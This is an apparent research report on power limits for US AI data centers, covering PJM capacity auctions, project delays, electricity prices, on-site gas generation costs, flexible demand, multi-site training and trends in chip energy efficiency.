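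### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia. To make sure that enough plants will be available, it holds an auction in which owners promise capacity for a future year and receive a fixed daily payment per accredited megawatt. The reserve is the amount by which the plants' maximum output exceeds forecast peak demand. PJM sets its target so that a shortage should occur on no more than one day in ten years. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

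| Year, from June | Price per MW per day | Reserve | Target | Price × capacity bought ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 21.7% | 17.7% | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.6% | 17.8% | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.4% | 20.0% | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.4% | 20.0% | 16.4 |

The auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, left PJM 6,517 MW short of its requirement, the first shortfall since the auctions began in 2007. The next auction, in July 2026, left it 6,831 MW short. In its announcement of the July result, PJM (2026) wrote that it would have to operate with smaller reserves and more risk, though a shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain.

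In both auctions the price reached the maximum that FERC allows, yet the July auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW in the previous one. PJM held the July auction 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which is too little time to develop a gas plant. The price cap may also have discouraged investors. Without it, the price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos, an analyst at Aurora Energy, who concludes that the system fails to bring in new capacity.

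The shortfall depends heavily on the demand forecast, which includes data centers that don't exist yet. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, November 2026) reported that PJM's planned emergency purchase of capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies attributed this to utilities lowering their forecasts for large users. PJM's requirement implies a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW, so a 4% cut to the forecast would be enough to produce that change without any new power plants.

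A lower forecast can mean that the demand was never real or that it will come later. When PJM cut an earlier forecast, Jefferies told clients that it saw delays rather than weak demand, Utility Dive reported. PJM wanted more evidence of how fast developers could build when chips, electronics and construction were also in short supply, according to E&E News' *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US*. If a lack of chips delays the data centers, part of PJM's power shortage exists only in the forecast.

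The dispute matters for the next auction (for 2029/30), which PJM plans to hold from December 9 to 15, 2026. Consumer advocates from five states asked FERC on November 27 to postpone it (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). They argue that PJM shouldn't buy capacity for data centers that developers may never build.

### How many projects are late

In spring 2026, many news outlets reported that half of the US data center capacity planned for the year would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis trace the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article and the figures behind it to Sightline Climate, a data company. They say Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 and found only about 5 GW under construction. Axios describes Sightline's figures as worldwide, with 5 GW under construction and up to 11 GW more that developers had announced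 but not started.

Sightline's findings were milder than the headlines. It warned of delays but had recorded only nine cancellations. It also found that nearly 6 GW of data center capacity opened in 2025, a record, and that 2026 was on track to beat it.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each company counts:

| | Sightline Climate | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Mostly large, publicly announced ones, as SemiAnalysis describes it | Individual buildings, from local filings and satellite images |
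| Expected opening date | The developer's | SemiAnalysis's own estimate |
| A project counts as late if | It is likely to miss the developer's date | It misses SemiAnalysis's estimate |

For example, the company Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Anyone counting delays from announced dates would include the 300 MW, although SemiAnalysis never expected it to open in 2026.

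SemiAnalysis is probably right about the size of the build-out. Sightline's figure of 6 GW for 2025 is hard to reconcile with the power needs of AI chips, which had been roughly doubling every year and reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Some of those chips went into existing buildings or waited in warehouses, but hardly enough to explain the difference. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) projects that US data center capacity will grow from 62 GW in March 2026 to 152 GW by 2030. That is about 19 GW a year, close to SemiAnalysis's 21 GW for 2026.

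SemiAnalysis has weaker evidence that projects are on time. Over six months, it changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that others build and lease out. So few projects slipped further than the company had already assumed, but developers may still have missed the dates they promised their customers. Such delays are common, and Sightline found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

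Most of the delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe in detail had little to do with the grid. A shorter interconnection queue would not have helped two of the projects, in New Jersey and Texas. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its builder planned to finish a 50 MW building in four months. Late equipment and slow installation stretched that to ten or eleven months, which is still fast. At a site in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was preparing for CoreWeave, the causes of delay included permits, bad weather and a redesign for newer Nvidia chips.

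### Local opposition

In one month of 2026, Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for moratoria (temporary bans) on data center construction, including some in New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and the use of land and water. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted bans.

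The industry has lost little capacity to the bans so far. The Indiana counties had no data centers, and Maine, where the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition often ends early proposals but only delays projects that already have funding and equipment. That seems right for 2026, though the count excludes sites that developers never proposed because they expected a fight. Sightline expects the bans to spread and cancellations to rise.

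A long delay can do nearly as much damage as a cancellation. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in southern New Mexico that would make its own electricity from gas. On March 20, 2026, the state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. Three days later, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state's environment department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision on the air permits from April to July. In May, FERC opened a full review of the pipeline's route. In June, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the site to first get power in 2029.

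### The effect on electricity prices

PJM's capacity prices are the clearest case of data centers raising other people's bills. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion to data centers, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. Spread evenly over PJM's 67 million people, $6.3 billion is $94 each for the year. The true amount is lower because many suppliers own power plants or have long contracts that protect them from the auction price.

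Capacity is only one part of an electricity bill, which also covers the electricity itself and the wires that deliver it. PJM's total wholesale prices had risen by more than 40% from the third quarter of 2024, according to Joint Consumer Advocates (2026). Other factors, such as the price of gas, also contributed to that increase.

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) blames PJM's rules instead. It estimates that household bills in the region rose by about 20% and that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The two explanations are compatible. The market monitor asked what the auction would have cost without data centers under the same rules, while Boswall and colleagues asked what it would have cost with them under better rules. Both demand and rules can greatly affect the price when supply can't respond in time.

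ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* argues more broadly that whether households pay depends on the rules. PJM charges customers for capacity years ahead based on forecasts, so bills can rise before a data center exists. Texas pays generators only for electricity they deliver, and similar growth there hasn't caused the same jump. Technology companies help fund ITIF, a think tank, but research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supports part of the argument. Between 2019 and 2024, the research found, average retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of their wires over more sales. This works only while the grid has spare capacity, which PJM has run out of.

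### New connection rules in 2026

Several of the rule changes in 2026 are meant to make data centers either pay for the capacity they need or do without power when it is scarce. PJM's "connect and manage" proposal would let a large user connect before there is enough generation to supply it. *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026) explains that data centers without new capacity of their own would have to cut their use when demand is high, unless they took part in PJM's emergency purchase.

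In that purchase, PJM would buy new capacity for up to 15 years and charge the cost to the large users whose growth made it necessary. FERC accepted most of the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the costs. Under the revised plan (PJM, 2026), PJM would take bids from March 1, 2027, and pay at most $555 per megawatt per day on average. At that price, the 470 MW for a 500 MW data center would cost about $95 million a year. Such a site costs roughly $4.25 billion a year in total, so its owner could easily afford this.

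PJM has also created a fast track for up to ten new power plants a year. It accepts only plants of at least 250 MW and aims to connect them within 36 months, which in practice favors gas over batteries and renewables. It speeds up studies and approvals, but not turbine deliveries.

The US energy secretary asked FERC in October 2025 to consider national rules for connecting users larger than 20 MW to the high-voltage grid. Until then, states and utilities had mostly set their own rules. Energy Central reported that in April 2026 FERC was still working on the national rules and also told PJM to revise its terms for data centers built beside power plants.

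### CSIS's case, and the comparison with China and Ireland

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Its main evidence was how much developers will pay to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI, for instance, ran its Memphis data center on rented mobile generators, which cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS attributed the wait to a shortage of capacity at peak demand. The maximum output of all US power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW, but most of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. Applying PJM's accreditation ratings to the whole country shows that capacity at peak demand did not grow and may have fallen. Each new gigawatt of data centers therefore needs a new gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region.

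CSIS makes a strong case that power is short, but it hardly examines whether chips might be scarcer, and memory has become much harder to get since it wrote. Sources also disagree about which part of the power system is short. S&P Global says the main limit is transmission lines and substations, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call generation a major bottleneck and transmission another. They may differ only on timing, since S&P Global also expects that unconstrained growth would leave the country short of generation by 2028. New transformers could then connect data centers to the grid, but the grid would have no spare capacity to supply them.

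China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced AI chips. It generated about 10,000 TWh in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and added about 430 GW of power plants that year, more than 80% of them solar and wind. Even at PJM's ratings, which weren't designed for China, the additions would come to about 100 GW of accredited capacity, compared with roughly 15 GW a year in the United States. But US export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, and Chinese factories make fewer and less efficient ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a Chinese system from 2025, does about 1.7 times as much computing as an Nvidia NVL72 rack and uses about four times the power. China has enough electricity to tolerate this inefficiency, which would be a serious drawback in a country short of power. That hasn't been enough to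 make up for the shortage of chips, and S&P Global finds the United States well ahead in both existing and planned data center capacity.

Ireland, like Northern Virginia, is short of grid capacity. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, compared with less than 5% in the United States. In 2022, the grid operator, EirGrid, ruled out new data center connections around Dublin until about 2028. In December 2025, the regulator decided that new data centers must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. Developers asked for more connections than the grid could supply even though electricity in Ireland is expensive.

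## Generating power on site and other ways to avoid the wait

A developer that can't wait years for a grid connection can build a power plant at the data center instead. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the meter where the utility's wires meet the site's. Nearly all of these plants burn natural gas. Some will run for as long as the data center does, but most are the main source of power only until the site is connected to the grid. The owner then keeps the generators as backup or moves them to another site.

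### Gas turbines, gas engines and fuel cells

Large combined-cycle plants take too long to develop, so data center developers mostly buy smaller machines. A gas turbine burns gas to spin a set of blades, and some models are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. A gas engine has pistons, like a car's. A fuel cell has no flame. It takes hydrogen from the gas and combines it with oxygen in a chemical reaction that produces electricity. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025, with installation included in the cost:

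| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks |
| Turbine based on a jet engine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for large ones |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Depends mostly on one maker | Weeks |

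Turbines have since become harder to get. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) report that the earliest open delivery slots are now after 2030. One buyer took over someone else's earlier slot for 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. Many developers have turned to engines, which more companies can make and utilities seldom buy. INNIO, which makes the popular Jenbacher engine, could produce 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 and plans to nearly triple that by 2030.

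The drawback of engines is that a large site needs so many of them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500, each producing 4.25 MW. If every engine needs minor servicing after 2,000 hours of use, as Pandey and colleagues assume in a similar example, mechanics will have to do about 40 services a week.

Fuel cells cost about twice as much, and their working parts need replacing every five or six years. They emit carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that slows permits for turbines and engines. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, planned to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. The largest fuel-cell plants running at the end of 2025 produced only tens of megawatts, while Oracle's campus in New Mexico is supposed to have 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

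### What on-site electricity costs

At $2,000 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of generators costs $2 billion, which adds 4–6% to the $35–47 billion it takes to build and equip a site. But the generators have to power more than the IT equipment. The Shackelford County campus has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.64. Most of the extra capacity is for cooling on the hottest days, and a margin of 10–17% keeps the site running when engines fail or need servicing. At the same ratio, a site with 1 GW of IT capacity needs $3.3 billion of generators.

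Epoch AI's model site uses 7.1 TWh a year. Applying the model's yearly rate for buildings, 13%, to the generators gives a price per kilowatt-hour:

generators: $3.3 billion × 0.13 / 7.1 billion kWh ≈ 6 cents

gas: 10,000 BTU × $4 per million BTU = 4 cents

maintenance: about 1 cent

The total is 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. The gas price and the maintenance cost are round assumptions, and each extra dollar per million BTU (the unit in which Americans buy gas) adds one cent to the total. The 10,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour is typical of small turbines, while a fuel cell needs 6,000–7,000.

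Holbrook and colleagues put the typical cost of a plant for 1 GW of IT capacity at about $5 billion. The cost is probably that high because equipment prices have risen and an isolated plant also needs batteries and switchgear. The table compares both plants with grid power. In the last row, the owner gets a grid connection after three years and can't sell or reuse the generators.

| Source of power | Price per kWh | Electricity per year ($ billion) | Site's total per year ($ billion) | Increase |
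|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8.3 cents | 0.6 | 8.5 | – |
| $3.3 billion plant, used for 14 years | 11 cents | 0.8 | 8.7 | 2% |
| $5 billion plant, used for 14 years | 14 cents | 1.0 | 8.9 | 5% |
| $5 billion plant, used for 3 years | 33 cents | 2.3 | 10.2 | 20% |

Actual prices are similar. In *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, Fowlie (2026) reports that Meta's ten-year contract for two 200 MW gas plants in Ohio costs 14–16 cents per kilowatt-hour. She also cites Rabobank's national range of 10–16.5 cents for on-site gas, compared with 9–9.5 cents for grid power.

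The comparison slightly overstates the extra cost, because an off-grid site can often do without diesel backup generators, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate cost about $1 million per megawatt. The grid's reliability used to be a strong argument for using it. It is available 99.93% of the time on average, but AI companies now accept more interruptions. Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its own AI data centers, which allows almost 88 hours a year without power.

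Using a plant for only three years is expensive, which is a good reason to rent generators or move them to the next site. Even so, 33 cents is well below the 58 cents that an AI cloud earning $12 billion a year per gigawatt could afford, though slightly too much for one earning $10 billion. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a model developer could earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days, but they assume revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At $12 billion, it would take five months of revenue.

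### Solar with batteries, and nuclear power

Solar panels need neither a gas pipeline nor an air permit. In Sparks, Nevada, the developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data center since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months. At that rate, the data center would be without power for 70 hours a year, compared with six for the average grid connection.

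By a rough calculation, solar could compete on price. The model site draws about 0.8 GW on average. Panels in a sunny region average about a quarter of their maximum output over a year, so the site would need roughly 4 GW of them, including a margin for short days and battery losses. It would also need about 12 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. Assuming $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost $7.2 billion, and its electricity would cost about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is close to the price of on-site gas, but the system couldn't power the site through several cloudy days in a row.

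Developers still choose gas almost every time, even in West Texas, where land is cheap and sunshine plentiful. Fowlie guesses that speed matters most, since a solar farm needs several kinds of equipment that can arrive late, and it is hard to move to the next site. Engines and turbines also make it easier to trip circuit breakers during a short circuit. They supply five to ten times their normal current, while the electronics that connect panels, batteries and fuel cells supply at most about twice theirs. An off-grid site that relies on those electronics therefore needs extra machines to make its breakers work reliably.

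New nuclear plants are too slow to help this decade. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took over a decade to build and cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 GW, or around $15,000 per kilowatt. Pandey and colleagues don't expect small reactors to supply much new power before about 2029. Amazon has instead signed a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, but it won't get the full amount until 2032. Such a contract adds nothing to the total supply, because the plant used to sell that electricity to others.

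### xAI's Colossus sites

xAI was the first company to power a very large AI data center this way. Ostrovsky writes that it brought 140 MW online at Colossus 1, in Memphis, in 122 days. It avoided the wait for new equipment by renting turbines and truck-mounted engines that other companies already owned. The site later grew to about 300 MW and got a grid connection, and the generators became its backup.

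The AI chips' power demand at xAI's Colossus 1 jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. On a large grid, thousands of heavy spinning generators absorb such jumps. At Colossus 1, the strain fell on a few turbines and wore out their shafts faster, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries. S&P Global reports that Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, also has battery storage online or under construction.

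xAI began Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, when it bought a warehouse in Memphis. By August 22 the site had enough chillers to cool about 200 MW of equipment, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get as far. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* puts the generators at the two Colossus sites at 1.5 GW and counts nearly 60 turbines in satellite images.

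Part of that speed came from running some turbines without permits. Residents near Colossus 1 complained about the exhaust, and University of Tennessee researchers working for *TIME* found that nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply after xAI installed the turbines. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and legal disputes over the site continue.

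For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data center. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that federal emission standards apply to all but the smallest turbines. In March, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity.

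Few other developers can count on such treatment. A gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a full federal review, which can add years. According to Holbrook and colleagues, even a plant with good pollution controls reaches that limit at about 259 MW. The developer of Oracle's New Mexico campus split its turbines into two plants and proposed capping each plant's emissions just below 250 tons, but the state judged that it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developer then switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons, but the state's Supreme Court put the permit process on hold in August 2026.

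Fines do little to slow companies down. New Jersey fined the data center company DataOne $1.1 million over 62 gas generators, each the size of a truck trailer. An AI cloud with 100 MW would earn that in about eight hours. Fowlie argues that even a fine equal to the damage would be too small, because being first is worth much more to a company than getting the same technology a few months sooner is worth to everyone else. The company gains mostly by taking business from its rivals.

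On-site plants would also add to carbon emissions, because few of them use efficient combined-cycle turbines. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that all the planned US plants together would emit 345 million metric tons a year by 2035. That is 152 million more than if the same data centers used the grid. However, many of the plants will probably never be built.

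### How much on-site power is running

On-site generation has grown quickly from almost nothing. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* reported that 2 GW of gas plants were operating at data centers worldwide. By autumn, 4.9 GW was operating in the United States alone and 15.8 GW was under construction, according to figures from the data company Cleanview that Newsroom America reported in November.

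Some of that increase probably comes from better counting. In June, Cleanview counted roughly 1 GW under construction, or 1.2% of about 90 GW. Thomas (2026) wrote in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would bring it to only 4 or 5 GW.

The figure for operating plants is more certain. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. At Shackelford County's ratio of generator capacity to IT capacity, that would take 4.9 GW of generators, which matches Cleanview's count.

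Announced projects total much more but are a poor guide to what developers will build. Cleanview lists 115 GW of planned plants. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reports a figure of 189 GW from Global Energy Monitor. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor says it is "nearly impossible" to tell which proposals are realistic. Firm orders are a better guide, though some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026.

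Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site power by 2028, and expect such sites to make up well over half of new US capacity from then on. The 75 GW of orders would be enough for about 46 GW of IT capacity. But going from 3 GW to 40 GW by the end of 2028 would require more than thirteenfold growth in two years, and the plants under construction would power only about 10 GW. Nearly all the ordered equipment would have to arrive on time and be installed at sites with gas and a permit. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 is possible, but 2029 or 2030 seems more likely.

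### Using less power when the grid is busiest

A data center that cuts its power use during the busiest hours can use generating capacity that sits idle the rest of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new demand, without new power plants, if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%.

That is the electricity they would use in 22 hours at full power, but they would make partial cuts on more occasions, lasting 1.7 hours on average. For an AI cloud with revenue of $12 billion a year per gigawatt, losing 0.25% of its computing would cost $30 million, while opening a year late would cost $3.5 billion in profit. It could also avoid most of the interruptions by running on batteries during the cuts. At $200 per kilowatt-hour, two hours of storage for a site drawing 1.3 GW would cost about $0.5 billion.

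Not everyone does this, partly because the 76 GW is spare generating capacity, and a particular site may still need a new substation or power line. US data centers are also growing by about 20 GW a year, so the spare capacity would last less than four years. Most of the other obstacles are in the rules. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that utilities plan connections as if every user will draw full power at once, and that no system rewards large users for cutting demand. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* concedes that AI services might also be slower and less reliable on the hottest days.

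The rules for connecting to the grid have started to change. Since July 2026, Texas has let a data center connect at its full size before the lines are ready if the grid operator can cut its power use when the lines are overloaded. The operator might cut a data center from 150 MW to 100 MW, for example. Under another new arrangement, for sites with their own generators, a 1,000 MW data center might promise never to take more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself.

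Trials of flexible demand have been small. In Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by a quarter for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running. A cluster that size draws less than half a megawatt. A gigawatt site would have to do the same at thousands of times the scale, and reliably enough for grid planners to count on it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt that many data centers will adopt it soon.

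### Training one model at many sites

Few places can supply 10 GW to one data center, but many can supply a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined whether 23 sites, each near an existing gas plant with 300–800 MW to spare, could train a single model together. The sites lie between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect them.

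Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. After each batch, the sites would combine the adjustments they had calculated, so that all the copies stayed the same. The plan works only if this exchange is quick compared with the computing:

- The run would use 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP over about 100 days, with 1.8 million batches, so each batch could take about 4.8 seconds.
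- Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber.
- The model would have 72 trillion parameters. Sending an adjustment for each one would take about another 0.2 seconds at 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

The exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds per batch, which would lengthen the run by less than 5% even if all computing stopped during each exchange. Epoch AI estimated that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost without their chips.

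The calculation is strong evidence that distance is no obstacle to training a model across several sites. Google has already trained a model across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centers 1,000 km apart. But a company would need permits in many states, and a failure at one site could interrupt the whole run. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses until they can't get enough power for them.

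Splitting a training run across sites also doesn't increase the total supply of power. The plant with the most spare capacity on Epoch AI's list, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year, because it operates only when demand peaks. A data center there would need to cut its use at those times, or someone would have to build another plant. Most AI computing doesn't need a network linking sites, since experiments and serving already run as separate jobs that a company can place wherever it has power.

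### Data centers in orbit

Several companies have proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where the sun shines almost all the time and no one has to wait for a grid connection. The satellites would still need the same chips, so they could save only the cost of electricity and buildings, which is $2.4 billion a year for Epoch AI's site. If a satellite lasts five years and investors require a 9% return, that saving would justify spending about $9 billion up front to build and launch a gigawatt of satellites, not counting the chips.

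At 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power, roughly the figure for current communications satellites, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,000 metric tons. That leaves about $450 per kilogram to build and launch them. Launch alone has cost well over $1,000 per kilogram. *Terrestrial Energy Supply Constraints*, an anonymous analysis, suggests that orbit could become competitive between 2035 and 2040, but only if satellites get cheaper or last longer, or if investors accept lower returns. Until then, a $5 billion gas plant is a much cheaper way to avoid the grid.

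### Can US power supply grow in time?

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Ostrovsky made a similar case in July 2026. US electricity generation and demand have both barely grown in decades, so the slow growth in generation doesn't show that supply can't respond. Power is also cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can afford expensive power. It can get that power from gas turbines, from solar panels with batteries, or from the grid by cutting its use when demand is highest. If no single site is large enough, it can train across several. Ostrovsky thinks that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 and that supply will probably keep up.

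The cost part of the argument has held up well. Companies have ordered 75 GW of on-site generation at up to twice the price of grid power. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plan for an off-grid AI site larger than a gigawatt, but several such sites were under way within a year.

The part about speed remains mostly untested. SemiAnalysis forecast 21 GW of new US data centers in 2026, and on-site plants will power only about 2 GW of that. Nearly all the rest depends on the grid, often through connections that developers secured years earlier. If SemiAnalysis is right about the country's spare accredited capacity, that source is running out. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that, if data center demand is high, bottlenecks will prevent much new generation from reaching the grid by 2030. Existing gas and coal plants would instead run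 more hours, which adds energy over the year but no capacity at the peak.

Epoch AI is probably right that power won't stop AI's growth in the United States, but 2027 and 2028 could be difficult years. On-site plants would have to go from powering about a tenth of new data center capacity to powering more than half, while builders compete for the same electricians, transformers and pipelines.

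## How fast AI chips have become more efficient, and how far they can go

A developer that can't get more power can still do more computing if its chips become more efficient. AI chips have increased the computation they do per joule by roughly 30–40% a year, but companies have increased the power they supply to AI chips much faster.

### How much of the growth comes from efficiency

A site's computing rate is the product of two quantities:

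computing (FLOP/s) = power (watts) × efficiency (FLOP per joule)

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The record for electrical power doubled every ten months. Computing therefore grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, doubling every 23 months. Measured in doublings, about 70% of the growth in computing came from using more power, and the rest came from efficiency.

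The result matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which used the specifications of individual chips. Two other comparisons suggest a slower pace. One uses growth rates from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The other divides the yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity by the yearly growth in AI's power needs, which roughly double each year.

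| Comparison | Computing, growth per year | Power, growth per year | Implied gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record sites since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 43% |
| Leading AI supercomputers since 2019 | 2.5× | 1.95× | 28% |
| All AI chips, year to late 2026 | 2.6× | about 2× | about 30% |

The figure for record sites is the least reliable, partly because it is calculated from rounded numbers. "Seven months" could mean anything from 6.5 to 7.5, and "ten months" anything from 9.5 to 10.5, so the gain could be anywhere from 26% to 63% a year. The power estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80% of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

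The two records can also belong to different sites. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had the most IT capacity, about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW, but Epoch AI ranked it first in computing. Projections for mid-2026 gave Colossus 2 about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and New Carlisle 820,000. Colossus 2 therefore gets roughly 1.5 times as much computing per watt, probably mainly because it uses Nvidia's chips and New Carlisle uses Amazon's. Dividing one record by the other thus mixes progress over time with differences between chip designers.

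### Successive chips at one precision

The table compares Nvidia's main AI chips by rated speed per watt of rated power, all at the same precision. It gives a range for Rubin, the GPU in the Vera Rubin racks, because Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts in one comparison, while S&P Global (2026) gives a maximum of 2,300 watts.

| Chip | Year | Rated power (watts) | 16-bit (trillion FLOP per joule) | 8-bit (trillion FLOP per joule) |
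|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 0.07 | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.42 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.78 | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 |

Efficiency at 16 bits rose about 32-fold in eight years and then stopped rising. Rubin does no more 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the B200, and possibly less. Nvidia instead improved efficiency at lower precisions. At 8 bits, Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 times as much arithmetic per joule as the B200, a gain of 30–47% a year. A developer benefits from this only if its models work well with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. EPRI wrote in 2025 that most recent models had been trained at 16 bits but that a switch to 8 bits was likely soon.

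The trend also depends on the starting year. Efficiency rose sixfold between the P100 and the V100, when Nvidia added circuits designed for AI, but only 27% a year from the V100 to the B200. Published estimates also vary. The 40% estimate comes from nine widely used chips and has a range of 30–60%, while a study of 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, which EPRI also cites, found 26%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives both a 40% yearly gain and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but the latter implies only 29% a year. The lower rate better fits its own example of the B200, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier. For a fixed precision, 30% a year seems more accurate than 40%.

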